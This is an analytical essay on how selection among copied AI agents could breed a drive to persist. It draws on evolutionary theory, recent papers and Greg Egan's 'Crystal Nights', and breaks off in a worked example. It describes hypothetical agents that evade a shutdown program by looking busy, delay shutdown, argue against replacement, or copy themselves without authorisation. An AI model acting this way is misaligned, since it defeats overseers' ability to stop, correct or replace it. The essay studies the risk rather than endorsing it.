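# Evolved AI agents and the drive to persist: how selection could set artificial agents against human goals, in theory and in Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights"

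## Copying, selection and goals in artificial agents

Evolved AI agents are artificial agents whose features come partly from selection among copies and partly from a designer's decisions. An agent is a program that takes actions to bring something about, such as a bot that trades shares or a language model that runs commands on a computer and works through a task for hours. People often copy such programs, change the copies, keep some and delete others. After enough rounds, the surviving agents may have traits that nobody asked for, possibly including a tendency to persist.

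Greg Egan built a story on this possibility, "Crystal Nights" (2008), in which a billionaire evolves intelligent creatures inside a computer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armies could bring it about with no such project. The argument has four steps:

1. People or programs copy agents, and the copies differ from one another.
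2. Variants that last longer or spread further make up a growing share of the agents in existence.
3. In some of these variants, persistence becomes an internal drive, something that steers the agent's choices.
4. The drive meets a person who wants to change, stop or replace the agent.

No step guarantees the next. Copies can differ in ways that don't affect how long they last. A computer virus can spread for years without having anything that could be called a drive. An agent with a strong drive to persist won't come into conflict with anyone over it as long as everybody is happy to leave it running.

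### Lewontin's three conditions

The first two steps are ordinary evolutionary theory, and the theory is more general than its usual examples suggest. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, working or behaviour (variation).
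- Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).
- Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential propagation, or differences in fitness).

While all of these conditions hold, the population evolves. In a 1985 passage that appears in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin reworded the second condition to say that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. This version is easier to apply to software, and it is what "heredity" means from here on. "Fitness" means a variant's expected contribution to the next period's population, counting both its own survival and the copies it leaves.

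Lewontin notes that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, so the conditions do not require genes. He also does not require scarcity or a struggle. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

His best illustration is an experiment on molecules rather than organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a strand of RNA in a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken strands copied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, although both doubled every minute without the chemical. If the two started in equal amounts with the chemical present, and the materials lasted, there would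 be about 40,000 mutant strands for every original strand after an hour. RNA has no goals, so the experiment shows that selection does not require them.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and with AI this often happens. A company that runs a million instances of one model has a large population with almost no variation. If one instance finds a clever trick but closes without leaving a record, there is variation but no heredity. Two prompts that differ only in punctuation may pass that difference on faithfully for years, but if the difference has no effect, selection cannot act on it. Where all the conditions hold, the process is evolution in the full sense. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* claims that self-copying computer programs are real instances of evolution rather than simulations of it.

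### What there is to copy

The idea that a machine could copy itself and pass on changes goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who presented it in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann's death and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann pictured a machine floating in a container of loose elementary parts, picking them up and joining them together. To build another machine like itself, it would need a description of itself to work from. Its offspring would need that description too, so the description apparently has to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

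Von Neumann escaped the regress by using a single description, stored on a tape, in two ways. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and assembles a new machine. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. Because each machine is built from the tape, changes to the tape pass to all later generations, while damage to a machine's body does not. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann showed that such changes could lead to offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* give the example of an extra component that the machine carries but does not need for reproduction. A mutation in the description of that component alters the offspring, which can still reproduce.

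In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) carried out the same scheme with small language models. The tape is now a string of text, 1,791 bytes long in its simplest version. The string is both the program that trains a new model and the text that model learns to reproduce. When prompted, the new model writes out the string, with occasional errors, and the cycle begins again. Of the first model's 20 offspring strings, 14 were exact copies, and every error in the other six broke the program. Hintze therefore padded the string with comments, which a computer skips when it runs the code. In one viable offspring, "ever" had changed to "evs." inside a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the error.

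The agents that people use at work do not reproduce like this, but they have several parts that a person or program can copy. The most obvious is the file of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Copying it is easy and exact, and Hintze points out that this exactness prevents evolution, because selection cannot act on identical files. Variation arises when somebody trains a copy further on new material or merges it with another model. So an AI system that copies its own weights to a second computer has reproduced, but that alone does not make it part of an evolving population. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite cases of AI systems that copied themselves without authorisation, and acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

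An agent can also pass on the program code around the model, which controls when the model runs and how its answers are used, as well as its system prompt or its whole set-up. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before any request from a user, and anyone can copy and edit one in a minute. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and makes small edits to everything else (prompts, tools, stored notes, the order of operations). It runs the edited agent on real tasks and keeps an edit only if the agent solves something new without failing at what it could do before. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds memories and adapters to the list of what an agent can pass on. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model.

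Any of these can be a replicator, which here means anything that people or machines copy and whose own features affect how many copies they make. A replicator does not have to copy itself. Selection also shapes the bus timetables that Hintze mentions, which engineers improve by generating variants and keeping the best.

A single agent may contain several replicators, and selection can act on them in opposite directions, so it matters which one is meant. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle makes more copies of itself inside the cell than the normal one does, while fungi that carry only the abnormal particle die. Something similar could happen with a note in an agent's memory file. If the note's wording makes the agent likely to write it out again in every later session, the note spreads through the file, even if it makes the agent worse at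 its job and its owner more likely to delete everything.

### The copy and the lineage

"Persistence" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean copy persistence, in which one particular agent keeps running, or lineage persistence, in which a line of copies continues even if each copy is short-lived. The two often, but not necessarily, go together, since an agent has to run for a while before it can leave copies.

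Suppose an agent has a weekly computing budget and needs all of it to keep running. One variant spends its budget on running and never copies itself. A second variant spends the same amount on starting two copies of itself, each on a new account with its own budget, and then shuts itself down. After ten weeks, there is still one agent of the first variant, but there are 1,024 of the second, none more than a week old. The second variant fails on copy persistence, but its fitness is two per week against the first variant's one, so selection favours it as long as there are accounts to fill.

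A model in Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, shows a subtler form of the same conflict. Each member of a lineage chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, and then the environment, which is the same for all of them, settles which action succeeds. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and *b* succeeds otherwise. Members that chose the successful action leave *m* offspring each and the rest leave none. If a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses *a*, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

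log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*.

If *m* = 2 and *p* = 0.7, a member that cares only about its own prospects should always choose *a*, which gives it 1.4 offspring on average, against 0.6 for *b*. But a lineage in which every member does so dies out the first time that *b* succeeds, and its chance of lasting ten generations is under 3 per cent. A lineage that splits 70 to 30 between *a* and *b* grows by a factor of 1.4 when *a* succeeds and shrinks to 0.6 of its size when *b* does, so its long-run growth is about 8.6 per cent per generation. It lasts because 30 per cent of its members choose *b*, even though that will probably leave them without offspring.

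### Responses, drives and goals

The first two steps of the argument do not require an agent to have any inner tendency to persist. The third step does, and it depends on a distinction between a fixed response and a drive.

A fixed response is one action triggered by one event. For example, an agent's code might contain a line that restarts the program whenever the operating system closes it. This line keeps the agent running, and selection might well favour it, but it does nothing if the owner closes the cloud account instead.

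Another agent launches a copy when the operating system is about to close it, moves to a cheaper machine when its budget runs low, and argues for a delay when its owner plans to install a newer model. All these actions have in common is that they help the agent or its copy keep running. The natural explanation is a persistence drive, an internal state that makes the agent favour its own continuation, or its lineage's, across many situations. One way to tell the two agents apart is to run them alongside a security program that deletes anything that restarts itself. The first agent restarts and is deleted, while the second, if it knows about the program, does not restart. The term "drive" describes what organises the behaviour and does not imply that either agent feels anything.

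A drive can also be a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with another goal. For an agent that schedules surgeries in a hospital, the terminal goal might be a workable timetable. Getting tomorrow's staff list would be an instrumental goal, since the agent needs the list only to make the timetable.

An agent could value staying in operation as an end in itself or as a means to another goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent an instrumental reason to preserve itself, whether or not it evolved. Hendrycks also expects many agents to preserve themselves because they cannot achieve their goals once they stop functioning. But suppose a hospital truthfully tells its scheduling agent that a better scheduler will take over tonight. The agent no longer has a reason to resist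 if it valued staying in operation only for the sake of the timetable, but it still does if it valued staying in operation as an end in itself.

The evolutionary argument allows for both possibilities and adds a source of goals that an agent's makers did not choose. These goals are called endogenous because they arise within the agent, through selection or learning. Persistence might be one of them.

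### Breeders and ecosystems

How much the makers' wishes count depends on who does the selecting and who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines "evolvable AI" as systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and it distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and humans do not control the copying, as with rats in a city.

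*DarwinX* falls on the breeder side, since people choose the tasks and the rule for keeping an edit, even though a program applies the rule. Other cases are mixed. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether humans assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction, which gives four types of system instead of two. Robots may need human help with reproduction even when nobody selects among them, because a 3D printer cannot yet make a good motor or a logic board. Software doesn't have this limitation. System prompts that circulate online are also a mixed case, because people do all of the copying, but each person copies whatever looks useful that day and no one sets the criteria for the whole population.

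Rana and Singh think the distinction is too loose to govern with. They propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist into later versions, whether anything makes them vary, whether rewards, markets or survival alone select among the results, and whether it can act on the outside world through tools such as browsers and cloud accounts. A chatbot that answers questions without remembering them has few of these properties. An agent has most of them if it can rent servers, start copies of itself there and rewrite a memory file that the copies load, even if its owner has never thought of breeding it.

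## Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" and other stories of evolved machines

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is about Daniel Cliff, a breeder who loses his animals even though he controls every feature of their world. Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children under four. He has since bought the only process for making a new kind of processor, a solid crystal that computes with light and costs about half a billion dollars. He wants to use the crystal's speed to evolve conscious, human-level minds, because he expects a war over who will own such minds and wants to have his allies ready first.

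Greg Egan has a degree in mathematics. He told Farr (1997, *Piffle interview*) that he worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, before he wrote full-time. He describes the biology of the creatures in "Crystal Nights" in enough detail for a reader to check it against Lewontin's conditions.

### How the Phites copy themselves

The creatures, called Phites, look roughly like crabs and live in a simulated world named Sapphire. Their bodies are made of beads, small spheres with a few simple properties. Beads are larger than cells and visible to the right kind of eye. They multiply in plants, and animals get them by eating. Beads do not mutate, but a Phite can rearrange the ones in its own body. To reproduce, two Phites pool their spare beads and sculpt an infant, partly by copying each other's current bodies.

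Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from a tape, so they don't inherit changes to its body. A Phite, which has no tape, can rebuild its own breathing organs and, if the change works, build it into its young. Its neighbours can copy the change too. Heredity still holds in Lewontin's sense, but much of the variation comes from experiment and copying rather than accident. Reproduction also takes deliberate effort, because two adults must save up the beads and build each infant.

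### Culling and famine

Daniel's first method is to choose which species survive. Five blue Phites have caught a pink one and opened its body to see how it breathes in thin air. (The colours are labels for the human viewers.) The pinks have recently acquired a trait that turns their corpses to mush, which keeps rivals from copying them, so the blues examine their captive alive and then release it. Lucien Crace, who runs the project from day to day, is thrilled. Daniel decides to preserve both species so that each will keep the other sharp, and Lucien instantly erases ten million other Phites, leaving a few thousand on the planet.

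This makes Daniel a breeder in Müller and colleagues' sense, but only an occasional one. Between his decisions, the crystal runs too fast for anyone to watch. During that time Sapphire is an ecosystem, where whatever reproduces stays in the population, whether or not Daniel would have chosen it.

Eighteen months into the project, the Phites can work out what others know and distinguish it from what they know themselves. By the end of the second year they use simple tools, build shelters and grow plants, but they have no language, so Daniel uses hunger to push them further. Lucien blights the main food crops and introduces better foods that are hard to obtain, such as a plant that is edible only after tricky processing or a vicious prey animal. Most groups starve, and mutated cousins replace them. Daniel considers altering the Phites so that starvation kills them faster, but drops the idea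 when Lucien points out that they would spend less time desperate enough to try new things. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve before the Phites begin to talk.

Daniel scans a list of the Phites' topics of conversation and finds "Grief", with samples about the death of a child, a parent or a friend. He concludes that they are conscious. The entry is also the first sign of what his methods had favoured besides language. Nobody had selected for attachment to children, and Egan does not explain where it came from, but the Phites' biology supplies an obvious source. Couples have to work to make an infant, and those who did not care to do so had always been left without offspring.

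### An end to death and birth

Daniel makes the Phites immortal that same night. Since a crystal has limited room, he also gradually reduces their fertility to zero. Lucien asks how they can shape creatures they can no longer select, and Daniel answers that they will do it by killing off bad ideas and spreading the ones they want. Daniel freezes Sapphire for eighteen months, sells his shares in his company and has two more crystals built. One makes room for a larger population. The other runs software, which Lucien calls the Thought Police, that monitors the Phites and steers their culture.

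The Phites no longer have young, so selection can no longer act on their bodies. It still acts on their ideas, which spread, vary and die out. The Thought Police software controls this selection as a breeder would, promoting the beginnings of writing, mathematics and science and limiting the spread of laments for the old life.

The change is less complete than Daniel describes. He still keeps food scarce enough to force improvements in farming and trade, and he still alters the Phites' instincts directly. One kind of death also remains, since some Phites kill themselves rather than live in a world without children. With no births, these deaths can't produce evolution over generations, but they do leave a population of Phites who can bear to go on living. If anything, that should have weakened the population's wish for children.

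Couples still want children and keep sculpting infants that never come to life, which Egan compares to one stillbirth after another. Daniel changes their basic drives so that pooling their beads should be enough to satisfy them, but many go on trying to shape the useless puddle into something that breathes. Egan attributes this to "some kind of cultural or emotional inertia" without saying which.

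In the previous section's terms, Daniel has edited a response but left the drive behind it intact. He can change what a Phite feels like doing with a heap of beads. But the Phites also express their wish for children in elegies, then in attempts to restore fertility by redesigning their bodies, and finally in experimental physics. No single instinct would produce all of these. Selection for the wish ended when the births did, so the wish is a fictional example of a proxy goal that outlasts the selection that formed it.

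Daniel knows that the Phites want children, and he builds his plan on it. To have any, they will have to learn the physics of the outside world and design a bigger computer, which is what he needs from them. The plan works as long as they can't have children without him.

### The language he cannot read

Daniel can no longer understand the Phites because the Thought Police succeed in promoting the idea that Phites should improve their own brains. A recipe for "brain boosting" spreads across Sapphire, requiring only the Phites' existing skill of observing and moving beads. The boosted Phites then adopt a dense new language that the translation software cannot interpret. The old language had a simple structure and corresponded closely to visible behaviour, but the new one is abstract, and humans may have no equivalents for half of its concepts.

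Daniel can't see why this should be a problem, since his team has a full record of what the Phites did to their brains. Lucien freezes Sapphire, gives the translation software a whole crystal to itself and hires a dozen more computational linguists, but after six months they have made no progress. Although the humans have the complete anatomy, they haven't felt the effects of thousands of small changes, as the Phites who invented the boost had. Those Phites had developed an intuition for the changes, which they hardly ever put into words.

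So they settle for having Lucien slow the spread of boosting, aiming for about a quarter of the population to refuse it. He also promotes a traditionalist idea that the boosted should keep the others informed. Daniel now learns about his cleverest creatures only through what they choose to tell their slower neighbours.

Daniel also tries to recruit an informant, a boosted Phite named Primo who has amused some friends with the thought that a computer might one day contain a whole world. Daniel visits him in a Phite body, starts and stops the rain to prove who he is, and asks for his help. Primo asks whether Daniel stopped the Phites from having children, and whether he could have prevented the death of Primo's parents. He also asks why Daniel does not simply stop time in Sapphire until a bigger computer exists. Daniel replies that he is mortal, a war is coming, and he needs the Phites to build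 the computer for him. Primo says Daniel seems to have been badly prepared for the task he set himself. When Daniel asks him to work for him directly, Primo is silent. The scene ends with Daniel saying, "I gave you life. How can you refuse me?", and Egan never shows Primo accepting.

### The departure

When the Phites reach Sapphire's moon, they find a black monolith that Daniel has left for them. It lets them operate the Play Pen, a vacuum chamber in the basement of his San Francisco tower. The chamber contains fifty thousand movable microscope tips, arrays of lasers and samples of every stable element, and it stands centimetres from the crystals to keep signal delays short. Daniel has forbidden Lucien to slow Sapphire down. In a single day the Phites build a computer out of atoms, work out the standard model of quarks and catch up with human particle physics. Primo reports that the new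 computer will somehow help with the fertility problem. When the Phites start probing the space around the chamber with radiation, his reports show that they see this as a kind of astronomy.

That night Daniel is taking the elevator down to look at the machine when Lucien calls to say that it is producing power and that Daniel should get to the helicopter. An explosion burns sixty per cent of Daniel's body. Lucien's physicists tentatively conclude that the Phites made a small new universe and pulled the crystals and the Play Pen into it. The Phites took the hardware because the Thought Police would have stopped them from sending themselves out as data.

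The Phites' departure is barely a revolt. They make no threats or demands, and they take only the machines they live in and the one they were given to work with, so humanity loses only Daniel's investment. The energy released as they leave injures Daniel, more through heat than radiation. Egan gives no sign that they meant to hurt him or that they tried to avoid it.

The Phites' motive is not ordinary survival either. In Sapphire they could die only by choice, unless Daniel changed his mind. In the new universe they might have no power source and be as good as dead, and even the hopeful members of Lucien's team expect them to sleep until the first stars form. Every Phite is on the crystals that go there. Agents that cared only about preserving copies of themselves would need a strong reason to take such a risk, but agents that wanted descendants would have one.

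Another possible explanation is that Primo told the others what Daniel was and what he wanted them for, and they wanted to be out of his reach. The reader learns their reasons only through Primo's reports and Daniel's guesses, so this reading is possible. But the two motives are hard to separate, since Primo mostly resents Daniel for what he did about births and deaths. Daniel is certain that Primo betrayed him. Primo may have lied, or he may not have understood what he overheard, since Lucien had warned that he often didn't.

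### The suffering that evolution requires

Daniel's first choice to lead the project is Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher, who turns him down over dinner. She tells him that evolution "is about failure and death", and that an immense number of creatures capable of suffering lived and died on the way to human beings. Daniel replies that part of her job would be to minimize the suffering. She asks what right they have to inflict any. He says that she is surely glad to exist, whatever her ancestors went through. She agrees, but says that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately and that humans could not have come about any other way, whereas AI researchers could take longer and design a mind with more care.

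Julie has the stronger argument here. During the famines, hunger drives the Phites to invent, which is why Lucien objects to a quicker death for them. Daniel thinks of suffering as a side effect that a considerate breeder can reduce, but he relies on the Phites' desperation and can't relieve much of it without slowing their progress.

To his credit, Daniel ends the culling and the famines as soon as he believes that the Phites are conscious, at considerable expense. But he recognises consciousness by reading their conversations about grief, so he can't detect it until they have learned to talk. Until then, he tells himself that their pain is as shallow as the reflex that pulls a hand out of a flame. Egan raised the same worry in a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, saying that people might create conscious software and put it through a great deal of suffering without realising it.

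In *The Dust Theory*, a 2007 page of questions and answers about his earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), Egan says his biggest regret about the book is its uncritical treatment of intelligent life evolving in a simulation. He had come to think that anyone who really did this "would have to be utterly morally bankrupt". He doesn't object to genetic algorithms, which breed small programs to do simple tasks. But he calls it an abomination to breed, assess and kill sentient programs by the million, and he thinks an AI created that way would be entitled to despise its makers. Julie's speech in "Crystal Nights", which appeared a year later, follows the page closely. Aaron (2009), in *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week*, connects the story's title with the Nazi persecution of the Jews and sees it as a sign of how seriously Egan takes the matter.

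Not every reader accepts that the Phites could suffer. In *BSFA nominee*, a discussion on the website of Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's magazine, a reader named Abigail argued that pain evolved because a simple animal cannot look up how well it is doing, whereas a program can read its own score and so does not need pain. Others answered that the Phites have no score to read and live or die by the physics of their world, as animals do. This answer fits the story, since Lucien starves the Phites and does not grade them, and it shows that they need something that serves the function of pain. Whether it would hurt is a question about consciousness, and the story assumes an answer without arguing for it.

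Daniel also defends his project by saying that somebody worse will do it if he doesn't, and that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. Julie asks how his project would prevent the other person's, and he has no answer. Egan told Russell Blackford in 2009 that he was amazed by a similar real-world argument, which holds that people should hurry to hand the planet to a benign super-intelligent AI so that a hostile one does not enslave them.

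### Ability and docility

Julie's second objection is that the plan might not work. Daniel assures her that his creatures will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because "we can select for those traits." She asks whether he is hoping for supermen that wag their tails when he scratches them behind the ears, and suggests there may be "a bit of a trade-off there."

The Phites' departure looks like proof that she was right, but it is weaker than that. In every selection that Egan shows, Daniel chooses for ingenuity, planning or speech. He never once chooses for gratitude. When he ends death, he reflects that he will now have to instil loyalty through the Phites' ideas, since he can't breed them for it. So the story never tests whether a mind could be both brilliant and devoted. Daniel selected for one trait and expected the other to be there when he needed it. (Whether capability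 and control pull against each other in real AI systems is a question about developers and markets.)

### Other evolved machines

Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. The same paper had published his dialogue for and against Darwin's theory the year before, according to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In the letter, people do the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best, and as a result they end up serving the machines. Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler's machines need no drive to persist,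 because their owners depend on them and so keep them in existence.

Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941) is the story closest to "Crystal Nights", and Aaron calls Egan's story a modern update of it. A reclusive biochemist creates tiny living creatures whose generations pass very quickly, then threatens them with one disaster after another and collects what they invent to save themselves. His method is much like Daniel's, but his creatures remain obedient. The danger comes from a human banker who wants their inventions, and at the end the creatures protect their maker by sealing his island under a shield that nothing can penetrate.

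In two other novels, nobody directs the selection. Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) is set on a planet where an alien ship left its robots millions of years ago. The robots competed with one another for energy and materials, and the large, intelligent ones died out. The winners are fly-sized machines that need little power and form swarms when threatened. They defeat a heavily armed human expedition, though they have nothing that could be called a mind. The novel illustrates that selection for persistence need not produce intelligence, or even a drive to persist.

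James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) begins in much the same way but ends very differently. A damaged alien factory ship lands on Saturn's moon Titan and builds robots from corrupted instructions. The robots that can still get themselves copied increase in number, and a million years later they have given rise to an ecology of machines, including intelligent ones with cities, religion and heretics. The intelligent robots quarrel with one another at least as much as with the humans who come to exploit them.

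Chiang (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, is sceptical that selection could do so much without help. His digients are software creatures that a company called Blue Gamma breeds, largely for temperament, and sells as pets. When a digient seems especially resentful of its trainer or the other digients, the trainer flags it, and the company leaves its genome out of the next generation. Everything else comes from years of patient companionship. After a bad quarrel, two digients ask their owner to restore them to their state of a week earlier. They want to be happy again and are not troubled by losing the week, so Blue Gamma did not breed into them a strong attachment to continuing as they are.

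Chiang also describes an experiment like Daniel's. Researchers put copies of educated digients on private islands, run the islands at high speed and wait for a civilisation to develop. Every population goes feral. The researchers then impose hardships so that idleness has consequences. A few populations hold together, but none progresses towards advanced technology. One character, Derek, concludes that a mind needs other minds to cultivate it.

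The designers of Sophonce, a later engine for generating digients, do get some that will study alone for weeks, by favouring asocial and obsessive personalities and discarding the great majority. One of these, trained as a personal assistant, will work only for the man who trained him. Executives at a software company disguise themselves as that man when they try out demonstration copies, but the disguise never works for more than a couple of hours. The digient's attachment resembles the loyalty that Daniel wanted, but it ruins the deal. The company buys only his genome and saved earlier states, in the hope of retraining him to accept a new owner.

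### Stories as evidence

"Crystal Nights" presents a coherent series of events in which selection gives creatures a drive that nobody chose, the drive outlasts the selection, and it wrecks their owner's plans even though the creatures don't hate him. Someone who believed that evolved minds would be dangerous only if they were aggressive, or only if they feared death, would have to explain what is wrong with the example. A story can often raise this kind of challenge better than a general argument.

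The example is only as convincing as its steps, though, and Egan leaves some of them unexplained. The reviewer who opened the Vector discussion found the Thought Police too much of a hand-wave, because Egan says that they nurture mathematics but never explains how. The new universe is a bigger leap, but it matters less because the plot needed only an unguarded exit of some kind. But Daniel's middle period would be impossible if nobody could steer a culture as the Thought Police do.

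A story also isn't evidence of how likely its events are. Egan told Blackford that even the most scrupulous science-fiction writers make choices that let them tell the story they want, which is different from cautious prediction. He had complained to O'Keeffe that much of the genre is biased towards alarm and disaster. A story in which ten years of selection by starvation made simulated crabs only slightly cleverer would be hard to sell to a magazine, even if it were an accurate forecast.

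Sturgeon, Egan and Chiang each isolate a fast-living population and put it under hardship, but their stories end differently. Sturgeon's creatures obey their maker, Egan's leave him, and Chiang's never achieve much. Each outcome follows believably from the premises, and a reader cannot tell from the stories which one to expect from a real population of programs.

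## How selection makes persistent variants common

Evolutionary theory can partly answer the questions the stories leave unanswered. Anyone who knows how often each variant is copied and removed can calculate its later share of the population.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs two variants of an agent. Compliant agents stop when the company's clean-up program tells them to. Evasive agents often escape the program, for instance by looking busy whenever it checks for idle agents. In each period, say a week, the company copies 12 per cent of the compliant agents and removes 10 per cent. It copies only 11 per cent of the evasive agents, perhaps because they are slightly worse at their work, but it manages to remove only 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

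A variant's growth factor, *W*, is 1 plus its copying rate minus its removal rate. This gives 1.02 for compliant agents and 1.06 for evasive ones. The discrete replicator equation turns growth factors into shares:

*q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ *W*ᵢ / *W̄*

Here *i* labels the variant, *q*ᵢ is its share of the population now, *q*ᵢ′ is its share one period later, *W*ᵢ is its growth factor, and *W̄* is the population's average growth factor, weighted by the shares. A variant's share rises whenever its growth factor is above the average.

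If evasive agents start at 0.1 per cent of the population, the average growth factor is 0.999 × 1.02 + 0.001 × 1.06 = 1.02004. Their share after one period is 0.001 × 1.06 / 1.02004, or about 0.104 per cent, a change too small to notice. But the ratio of evasive to compliant agents grows by a factor of 1.06/1.02, about 1.039, each period, so it increases tenfold about every 60 periods. The two variants are equally common after ln(999) / ln(1.06/1.02) periods, which is about 180.

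| Periods | Evasive share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 1.0% |
| 120 | 9.2% |
| 180 | 50% |
| 240 | 91% |
| 300 | 99% |

The evasive variant comes to outnumber the compliant one, even though the company copies it less often, because each evasive agent lasts longer. A compliant agent lasts ten periods on average and leaves 1.2 copies, while an evasive agent lasts twenty and leaves 2.2.

Evasive agents can become the majority even while the number of compliant agents grows. If the company starts with 999 compliant agents and one evasive agent, after 180 periods it has about 35,300 compliant agents and 35,900 evasive ones. If it can't afford that many and deletes the surplus at random, the shares stay the same, because random deletion removes an equal proportion of each variant.

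If the company improves its clean-up program to remove more of the evasive agents, each extra percentage point removed per period lowers their growth factor by 0.01. With three extra points it is 1.03, and the variant still reaches half the population, but after about 710 periods. With four, the growth factors are equal and the shares stay constant. Above four, the evasive agents decline. At that threshold the company removes 9 per cent of the evasive agents per period. This is less than the 10 per cent of compliant agents it removes because the evasive agents also have a lower copying rate.

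But if the company waits until half its agents are evasive and then removes an extra five per cent of them each period, it needs about 700 periods to bring their share back down to 0.1 per cent.

The example also assumes fixed rates, but a variant's success often depends on how common it is. If the company becomes more alert as evasion spreads, so that the extra removal rate for evasive agents rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in their share of the population, the variant will settle at 40 per cent. If evasive agents instead hide one another, their extra removal rate could be six points when they are rare and fall by one point for every ten-point increase in their share. They would then decline if their share were below 20 per cent and spread if it were above.

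### Selection and transmission

Few traits come in just two forms. Agents might differ in how many minutes they delay a shutdown, and what matters is then the average delay. The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how such an average changes. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is an agent's value of the trait, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average value from one period to the next. An agent's relative fitness, *w*, is its contribution to the next population divided by the average contribution. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its successors (its copies, plus the agent itself if it is still running). E is the average over the agents in the first population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents with high values of *z* tend to have high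 fitness.

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of transmission. For example, four agents might delay shutdown by 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes and leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 successors respectively. Their average delay is 15 minutes. If every successor is exactly like its parent, the successors' average delay is 21.25 minutes, so selection has added 6.25 minutes.

If the company also installs an update that halves every successor's delay, the selection term is still 6.25, but the transmission term is −10.625 and the average falls to 10.625 minutes. Selection still favours delay, but the update lowers the average by more than selection raises it. For agents, the transmission term covers retraining, edited prompts, copying errors and anything an agent learns while it runs. It can also be positive. If a new base model makes all the company's agents more reluctant to stop,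 the average delay rises without any selection, so a rise in persistence does not prove that selection caused it.

Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses a version that matches Lewontin's conditions more closely:

Δ*z̄* = *H*² × *β* × Var(*z*) + E(Δ*z*).

Heritability, *H*², is the slope of successors' values against their parents' values. The selection gradient, *β*, is the slope of relative fitness against the trait, and Var(*z*) is the trait's variance. These correspond to heredity, differences in fitness and variation, and if any of them is zero, so is the selection term. In the example with the update, they are 0.5, 0.05 and 125, so selection contributes 3.125 minutes and transmission −7.5, for the same total as before, −4.375. The two versions divide the change differently because the first counts the update's full effect on the fitter agents' extra successors as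 transmission.

The Price equation is always true because it follows from its definitions, and Bourrat calls it "devoid of any empirical content". Gardner reports that critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team", and replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this answer. The equation specifies what someone would have to measure to find out whether selection is responsible for the persistence of a company's agents, but it cannot forecast how persistent they will be next year.

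### Persistence as a by-product

Persistence can spread because it helps agents last, but also because it accompanies another trait that people select for. For example, agents that save their progress and resume after an interruption may be better at long tasks, and the same habits may make them harder to stop. Persistence is then a correlated trait, meaning one that changes under selection on another trait because the two share a cause.

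Biologists predict such changes with Lande's equation, which extends the selection gradient to several traits at once:

Δ**z** = **G** **β**

Δ**z** lists how much each trait's average changes per generation, and **β** lists the selection gradients, which each measure selection on one trait with the others held constant. **G** is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries measure how far pairs of traits vary together through inheritance. For agents, "genetic" would cover whatever passes from one version to the next, such as weights, prompts and code.

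Suppose the company scores its agents on long tasks (trait 1) and on persistence (trait 2). The heritable variances are 4 and 3, and the covariance is 1.5. The company copies agents with good task scores, with a gradient of 0.2, and ignores persistence, so the second gradient is 0. Then

Δ*z*₁ = 4 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0 = 0.8

Δ*z*₂ = 1.5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0 = 0.3.

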